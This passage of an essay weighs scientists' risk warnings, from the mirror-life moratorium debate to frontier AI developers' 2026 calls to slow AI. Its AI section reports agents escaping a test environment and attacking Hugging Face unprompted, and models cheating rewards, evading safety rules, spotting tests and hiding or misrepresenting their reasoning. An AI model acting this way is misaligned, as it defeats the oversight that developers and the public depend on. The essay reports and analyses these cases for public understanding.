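David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak. Short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Other scientists note that some sugars on the surface of germs already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognizes both.

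Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sides' evidence is consistent with an antibody response that appears in some studies and not in others, but it does not establish how well a body would cope with a living, multiplying mirror bacterium. They argue more convincingly that antibiotics can protect a patient, but that nobody could treat all the world's forests, crops and wild animals.

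Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror organisms would be at a competitive disadvantage and that the alarm came too early. He later put them at "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity. The researchers who issued the warning agree that mirror organisms would be worse at finding food but think that freedom from predators might outweigh this. They defend the timing by arguing that a warning is most useful before anyone has built such an organism. Oehm makes the same point about the intermediate steps, which scientists doing other research may take before anyone has discussed whether to allow them.

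Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable or stable outside very controlled conditions. That is true, but it doesn't make them safe. To decide against building them, a person needs only to think that the expected harm is greater than the benefit. If p is the chance that a mirror bacterium would cause a catastrophe, H the harm and B the benefit, the rule is

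p × H > B

The benefit B looks small because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without bacteria. So even someone who agrees with Ellington that p is low could support a ban on mirror bacteria.

### Where to draw the line

The harder dispute is about the research that leads up to mirror bacteria. Zhu and others fear that a broad moratorium would block useful medical work for the sake of a speculative danger. Mirror molecules can last longer in the body than ordinary drugs and are less likely to provoke immune reactions. Adamala and colleagues tried to answer this concern in advance by exempting most of the work:

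| Research | What the 2024 article recommended |
|---|---|
| Mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for medicine or basic science | No new restrictions, but consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA and its building blocks |
| Ordinary synthetic cells | Continue, in most cases |
| A mirror ribosome | No specific recommendation |
| A complete mirror genome, or all the proteins for a mirror cell | Prevent |
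| A mirror bacterium | Do not permit, even with built-in safeguards |

People now disagree mainly about whether to make a mirror ribosome. Adamala would stop before that point, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemists can. He sees a fundamental gap between such a tool and a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Even Ellington, who worries little about mirror bacteria, has suggested that the ribosome might be a red line. With a mirror ribosome, a test-tube mixture that makes proteins might be able to copy itself, and somebody could then enclose the mixture in a membrane.

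The rule for the bacterium needs another term here. Let q be the extra chance that someone builds a mirror bacterium because mirror ribosomes exist. The ribosome is then a bad bet if

q × p × H > B

where B is now the benefit of the ribosome. If p is 1% and q is 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, a tenth as high as for building the bacterium, while the benefit is probably larger. Adamala and Zhu disagree mostly about q, which depends on how hard the later steps are. They could narrow that disagreement without settling whether mirror bacteria would be deadly.

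Esvelt argues that no economic gain could justify risking humanity's future. By that reasoning, H is so large that almost any q would be too high, and even mirror proteins would be hard to allow, because they bring a mirror cell slightly closer. The authors don't go that far, since they make exemptions. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of the bacterium, so that a small violation would not be a disaster. He also helped found a company that explores mirror proteins, and his position protects that business, though Zhu and Perrin, who doubt the danger, also want to protect work on mirror molecules.

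### The response so far

In February 2025 some participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life, which shows that concern had spread beyond the original authors. In June more than 150 experts discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle News. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) reported that the authors also planned events at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore.

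The US National Academies held a two-day workshop that September. The speakers did not agree on a position. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one participant's view that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking and another's that it was too early to choose measures against it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the authors advise, had asked for the workshop. Coefficient Giving, which had paid for Esvelt's early research, helps finance the fund. A critic could fairly say that Coefficient Giving has done much to put mirror life on the agenda, but skeptics also spoke at the workshop.

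UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, which affects laboratories more directly than UNESCO's recommendation because they need funding. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror organism cheaper to build and allow more people to build one.

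That July, in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged the US government to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected others of doing so, and to work with China to prevent it. They argued that secrecy or an agreement only among allies could start the competition it was meant to prevent. They took the danger as their starting point, and one of them, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the 2024 article, so the paper was not an independent check on the science.

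### What stopping cost

Adamala and her colleagues gave up very little that they already had. Nobody had built a mirror cell, no company was selling one, and the two NSF grants came to less than 1% of the estimated half a billion dollars. Mertz had been one step from cloning a gene in 1972, whereas a biologist who dropped mirror cells in 2024 lost a project that might not have worked before 2040. No group is known to be actively building a mirror organism, although Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have stated that goal.

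Adamala also continued closely related research. In July 2026 she and Aaron Engelhart announced SpudCell, which University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes as assembled entirely from nonliving chemicals. It uses molecules of ordinary handedness, so it is the kind of work that the 2024 article supported continuing. But a reliable way to build ordinary cells is half of what a mirror cell would require, and Adamala told Quanta Magazine that she had a blueprint and a full list of SpudCell's ingredients. SpudCell breaks down after about five generations, probably because of its ribosomes, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* Solving that problem would help ordinary synthetic cells and also remove one of the obstacles to mirror ones.

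This is consistent with the warning if the controls on mirror genomes and proteins hold, because an ordinary recipe is useless without mirror ingredients. But it means that the warning's best-known author gave up an ambition rather than a career. Suppose that 90 of 100 sincere builders would drop such a distant project, and that 60 of 100 insincere ones would too, because they had equally attractive work to do. Stopping would then raise the estimated chance that a builder is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

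The way the authors reached their view is better evidence of their sincerity. They spent months looking for reasons to think mirror life was safe, and some publicly admitted that they had overlooked a danger in their own plans. Their rewards were modest. They gained attention and influence over policy, but the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for the research behind the warning.

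Another reason so many people agreed so quickly is that they had little to lose. Researchers could renounce mirror bacteria without closing a laboratory or losing a market to a rival. Zhu and others who expect mirror ribosomes to produce medicines would lose more by giving them up, and researchers have not agreed to stop that work.

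## Warnings from frontier AI developers and how they are judged

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already sell the systems they warn about, whereas the biologists who renounced mirror bacteria had no product on the market. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its main rival, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". By the end of November the heads of both companies were asking for limits on AI progress, though both intended to keep building.

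### Early warnings, 2015 to 2024

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He helped found OpenAI that December and is now its chief executive. He can't have written the post to sell ChatGPT, which came out more than seven years later, but the post makes it harder to understand why he went on to build the technology he had warned about.

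Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, quit Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He gave up a senior job, though at 75 he had less of a career to lose than a younger researcher.

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign, and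 as a result it did not commit the companies to any action. In March, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading labs.

The executives did ask governments to act. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that month that AI needed regulation, and he supported licenses for the makers of the most advanced models. *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever, proposed an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear programs. But it argued against trying to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The three expected enormous benefits from it, and they thought preventing it would take something like global surveillance because costs were falling and more developers were joining in.

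In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection against retaliation. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. If they were right, an employee's silence in those years was poor evidence of a lack of concern.

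### The letter of July 2026

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

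A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) later reported a total of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore hardly an act of defiance at Anthropic or OpenAI, although 267 people, almost a quarter of those on the saved list, withheld their names.

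The signers said no lab could risk slowing down alone. This argument is a reason to ask the government for help, but it also meant the companies could keep going at full speed until the government acted.

### A researcher who left and two who stayed

Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On September 8 he wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do.

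Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from his warning if frightening people raises the value of AI companies. But he had just called OpenAI irresponsible, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote it.

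He feared that a company under pressure to race would start skipping steps in overseeing its models, and he thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. He also said that models now detect when people are testing them. But he did not claim to have seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so his post is better evidence of what researchers believe and expect than of misconduct at either company.

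Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, his colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Neither man called for any action in his post.

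Hubinger's figure is a judgment, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds. Axios notes that people in AI labs can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. To people outside the labs, it can sound like a literal 10% risk, which nobody would accept when boarding a plane.

It is hard to say how much speaking up hurt Hubinger and Marks. Anthropic was weeks from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Some observers called Hubinger's post a terrible blunder. If they were right, it put him at some risk with his employer. Others called it calculated "fear marketing", which would have helped the company.

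### What staff said anonymously in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

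Some technical worries concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A capable model can learn to cheat for a higher score, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers also used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading version of it.

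An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the staff are worried.

Anonymous sources are harder to assess than Coxon because readers can't examine their motives or access. But the sources got no fame from talking and could have lost their jobs.

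### What the executives proposed

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies had to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

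1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman backed pacing AI development and said it would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

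On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He still opposed a pause because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and because he thought companies could build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". The company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve future ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment.

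Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the labs would agree on a series of thresholds, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

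They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They also did not solve a problem they had raised in 2023, when they argued that preventing superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. A shared limit has a similar problem, because developers who ignore it could overtake those who obey it.

### How to measure a limit

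On November 22 Pachocki had suggested a yardstick called perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If p is the probability that it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss was down to about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to about 2.1, where a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. Because such a small drop accompanied such a large change in ability, even a slight difference between two labs' tests could matter a great deal.

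Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss alone would make a poor limit. Each lab tests its models on its own code, so the labs' scores are not comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index Anthropic uses.

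Kaplan warned that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The employees who spoke to Axios had blamed that method for models that cheat and evade safety rules. Kaplan also wanted outside evaluators working inside the labs, which neither OpenAI essay had proposed.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At 52%, a year's progress would take

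1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years

The estimated delay ranges from about 16 months to almost three years. Labs under a real cap would put more work into other methods, so the actual delay would probably be shorter. Ivanov also doubts that the estimate would apply to the leading companies' private models. Still, it suggests that Kaplan is right that a cap on perplexity would not stop progress, but that a cap might delay it long enough to be useful.

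Pachocki kept pressing for an agreement. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on December 7.

### What the warnings cost

| Who warned in 2026 | What they asked for | What they gave up or risked |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, who left | That other staff rethink their work | His job and his unvested Anthropic shares |
| Hubinger and Marks, who stayed | Nothing specific | Possibly their standing at a company about to sell shares |
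| Anonymous staff | Anything from holding back releases to ending training | Their jobs, if their employers identified them |
| Amodei | Evaluators, speed limits and a law | At least six weeks' delay on the next model, and a 14-day wait |
| Altman and Brockman | Shared limits tied to safeguards | A paused training program |
| Pachocki and Kaplan | Shared measures of progress | Private data that helps competitors |

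Outsiders can check few of these costs. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped during training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that a shortage of computing power that month also led OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of computing power can make up for part of the loss from a pause by using the freed computers to serve paying customers.

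Anthropic's delay did not obviously hurt its shareholders either. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise makes it harder to call the announcement a sacrifice, although a single morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the improved security or expected a law that would also slow competitors.

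OpenAI more clearly put itself at a disadvantage by releasing its loss figures, which Pachocki acknowledged showed competitors where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who pointed out that it had shared more than Anthropic. Amodei argues that a company can push its competitors to behave better by setting an example. In this case his own company, Anthropic, followed OpenAI, publishing its figures twelve days after Pachocki's essay.

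### The charge of hype

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful and raise the companies' value. The timing of OpenAI's statements supports them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as a "generational leap" and announced three days later that it had built an "automated research intern". That same day, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Investors could read both announcements as signs that OpenAI was far ahead.

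But the timing also fits sincere fear, because a researcher who has just seen a large jump in AI ability has more reason to worry. The content of some warnings is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, yet Hubinger told the public that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence. The scientist and writer Gary Marcus called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products, which is the opposite of what advertising is meant to achieve.

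Private statements are better evidence against the charge of hype, because people have less reason to advertise in private. Hendrycks said in 2023 that many people in AI had expressed such fears only in private, and that signing the statement was a "coming-out" for some leaders. Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press but sound afraid among colleagues. Axios reporters spoke with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

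None of these conversations is on record, and some of the insiders knew they were talking to journalists. The conversations are also better evidence about researchers than about the people who decide how a company presents itself. A company can employ sincerely worried scientists and still benefit from the attention their fears attract.

### The charge that the leaders want to keep out competitors

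Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

Fixed costs partly support the charge. If embedded evaluators and audits cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and a company with $100 million would spend 20%. A law could avoid this by covering only the largest developers, and Amodei wants the law he proposes to cover frontier companies. A limit on capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up, but it would then prevent newcomers from overtaking them.

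Critics can also point to the dispute over open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign a summer 2026 letter supporting them. According to Willison, Amodei answered that powerful models could help authoritarian governments, hackers or people planning biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. That would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. But Amodei denied ever asking for a ban on open-weights models, and someone who feared biological attacks would have reason to worry about such models even without a commercial interest.

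OpenAI's lobbying is some evidence against the charge that it wants expensive rules to burden smaller competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted to burden its competitors should have welcomed the audits. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies.

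The lobbying is stronger evidence that OpenAI publicly asks for restraint but resists it when legislators propose it. Bores has his own quarrel with the industry because Leading the Future opposed his campaign for Congress. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, also criticized the lobbying, while praising OpenAI's latest ideas on audits and incident reports. A defender of OpenAI could explain its opposition to a particular bill by arguing that a patchwork of state laws is a poor way to control a global technology. OpenAI would still be more convincing if it named an audit requirement it would accept.

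### The charge of distraction

Others object that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already causing. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection to the letter calling for a pause, and pointed to exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Roose found skeptics who thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and who worried more about biased and incorrect answers.

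This objection was stronger in 2023, when AI systems could not carry out long attacks on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real but small damage by escaping human control, which is what the extinction warnings are about. Embedded evaluators might catch the next such attack, but they would do nothing about electricity bills or lost jobs, and a legislature has limited time for AI.

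### Sincere, but wrong or too timid

Some critics accept that the developers believe what they say. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that leaders such as Altman and Amodei hold a quasi-religious ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He doubts that agents using language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow group of agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and the ability to run unsupervised for days, and that the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue.

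Newport argues persuasively that an agent's danger depends on what people let it do. But companies give some agents hacking tools to find out how dangerous a model is, so ending the work would also end the tests. His description of the models as limited is also less convincing now. Two months after he wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof weakens an argument that relies on the models' limits, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

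Other critics think that the danger is real and the proposed response far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. The waits would then add up to at most

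6 × 14 = 84 days

The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days each time, or 360 to 540 days in total. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the voluntary 14-day wait, which he calls a first small step, is far too short, and the legal one might just be long enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that even a year or two of slower development would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and expects it to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause soon, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei and Lifland could both be sincere and still want very different policies, because they disagree about how long alignment will take and whether China would agree to slow down, which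 are their main points of disagreement.

### How politicians and the public responded

Politicians responded unusually quickly to Coxon's post. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing, but the ban has not become law.

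The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," because China would not. The White House has since moved a little toward the developers' position. Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how capable a model can be.

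Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Another researcher, Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". His post had about 1 million views. The three men gave similar warnings, and Leike was more senior than Coxon, so the numbers don't measure how credible each one was. Lichtenberg suggests that people may have found the claim more plausible simply because they kept seeing it, which can happen whether a warning is true or false.

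He also thinks Americans were more receptive because they had turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls each found at least 71% opposed to a data center in their own area. These figures show the industry is unpopular, but people can object to a data center without believing that AI will kill them.

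The polls also don't show whether people trust a warning more when it comes from someone building the technology. An experiment could test this by showing readers the same warning, attributed at random to an AI company's chief executive, a researcher who had resigned or an outside scientist. A builder has inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome, so readers might trust the chief executive more or less than the outsider.

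## Where frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Defenders of AI developers point out that physicists built the atomic bomb and also warned about it, while critics ask why AI companies don't pause as biologists did in 1974. Both comparisons are useful but limited, because neither group included anyone like Altman or Amodei, who run companies that build and sell the technology and also tell the public that it could be catastrophic.

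### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 AI researchers tried to follow the biologists' example at the same site. More than 100 experts attended, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. They drew up 23 principles, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) and 5,720 people have signed. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", builders have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of their systems, and AI that rapidly improves itself should be strictly controlled. Amodei cited the danger of such self-improvement nine years later when he asked for a slowdown.

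The biologists had told laboratories which precautions each experiment required. The AI researchers named no experiment to postpone and nobody to check compliance, so a developer could sign the principles and carry on as before. Within a month, Hibbard (2017) complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the researchers had asked for openness only about the causes of harm and about AI in court decisions. He also wanted openness about the purpose and means of advanced systems.

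Blue and Hogan (2024) object in *Getting democracy wrong* that the 2017 organizers had a financial interest in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference. They quote Berg, who wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should raise concerns early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had lectured the biologists, organized a reunion that many of the original organizers attended. The participants agreed that the old model no longer worked, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

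Their contrast with 1975 is slightly oversimplified, since Stanford had already applied for its patent. Blue and Hogan also see the principles as a way for industry to keep control of AI governance, but the Future of Life Institute's later requests don't fit that view, because neither would have helped the leading companies. In 2023 it asked for a six-month pause on the largest models, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The order of events still counts against the 2017 meeting. The biologists paused before they wrote rules, while the institute published principles first and asked for a pause six years later, when companies had products to protect.

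Other critics fear that AI researchers will copy the biologists too closely. Stilgoe points out that the scientists of 1975 set the agenda for rules governing their own work. Shobita Parthasarathy raised her objection to the narrow agenda at a 2025 session on Asilomar and AI, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025). The 2017 agenda was broader, including privacy and shared prosperity, though the principles gave each only a sentence or two.

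### Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out. People constantly invoke Oppenheimer, but they mean different things by it. Christopher Nolan, who directed a film about him, says AI researchers call the present their "Oppenheimer moment". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*, takes this as a sign of how much change AI will bring. Klare (2025) uses the phrase to describe senior officials going ahead with a dangerous technology, as they did in the summer of 1945 after Germany's defeat. Senator Edward Markey, in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, recalls that the government ignored Oppenheimer's warnings. Because Oppenheimer advised using the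 bomb and later warned of an arms race, comparing an AI developer to him can be an accusation or a defense.

Commentators also disagree about how much power the physicists had. Posner says they felt powerless and lacked the authority to impose limits. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues instead that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a "profound moral and political responsibility". Posner's description fits 1945, when officials set aside the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, but the other view better fits 1946, when scientists helped win civilian control of atomic energy.

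Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb project had five things AI lacked: settled basic science, a clearly defined technical problem, the world's experts in one place, enormous funding and an urgent fear of the Nazis. The last two differences have faded. The bomb cost about $30 billion in today's money, and AI companies now spend far more than that every year. Many of their employees are also frightened, partly of the AI they are building. The first two differences still matter for judging warnings. Physicists understood fission before they built a bomb and knew at once that their test had worked, while AI developers train systems they only partly understand.

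Martin and Halina found one strong similarity: builders have little say over how others use their work. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, agree that scientists alone never controlled nuclear weapons or gene splicing, and conclude that self-policing "is never enough". They see differences between cases as useful in themselves, as does Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Before copying a nuclear policy, it helps to know whether it worked for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

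### The cases side by side

| | Bomb scientists, 1945 | Gene splicers, 1974 | Reactor engineers, 1976 | Mirror-life biologists, 2024 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and profit | Government project; nobody sells the weapon | Mostly universities; Stanford seeks a patent | A manufacturer, which they leave | Universities and institutes; no product | Companies that sell the technology; staff often own shares |
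| Who decides on building and use | The president and his advisers | Each laboratory | Manufacturer, utilities and regulator | Each laboratory and its funders | Company heads, with few legal limits |
| Secret or public | Secret until Hiroshima | Public | Public | Public | Public warnings, partly about secret models |
| Feared cause of harm | Deliberate use | Accidental escape | Accident or sabotage | Accidental or deliberate release | Misuse, accident or loss of control |
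| Expert agreement | High on the explosion, low on the politics | Low | High on the Mark I's flaw, low on the odds | High on some steps, low on others | Low on whether AI could kill everyone |
| Request | A demonstration or surrender terms before use | Defer two kinds of experiment | Strict conditions for keeping plants open | Don't build without compelling evidence of safety | Shared limits, outside evaluators and laws; some staff want training to stop |
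| Can the warner stop the work? | No | Yes, and rivals agree to stop too | No | Yes, and nobody is close to succeeding | Company heads can, but rivals may go on |
| How to check compliance | Inspect mines and plants | Nobody checks until funders set rules | Government licenses and inspections | Monitor sales of mirror DNA | Put evaluators inside companies; track chips |

### Profit, decisions and secrecy

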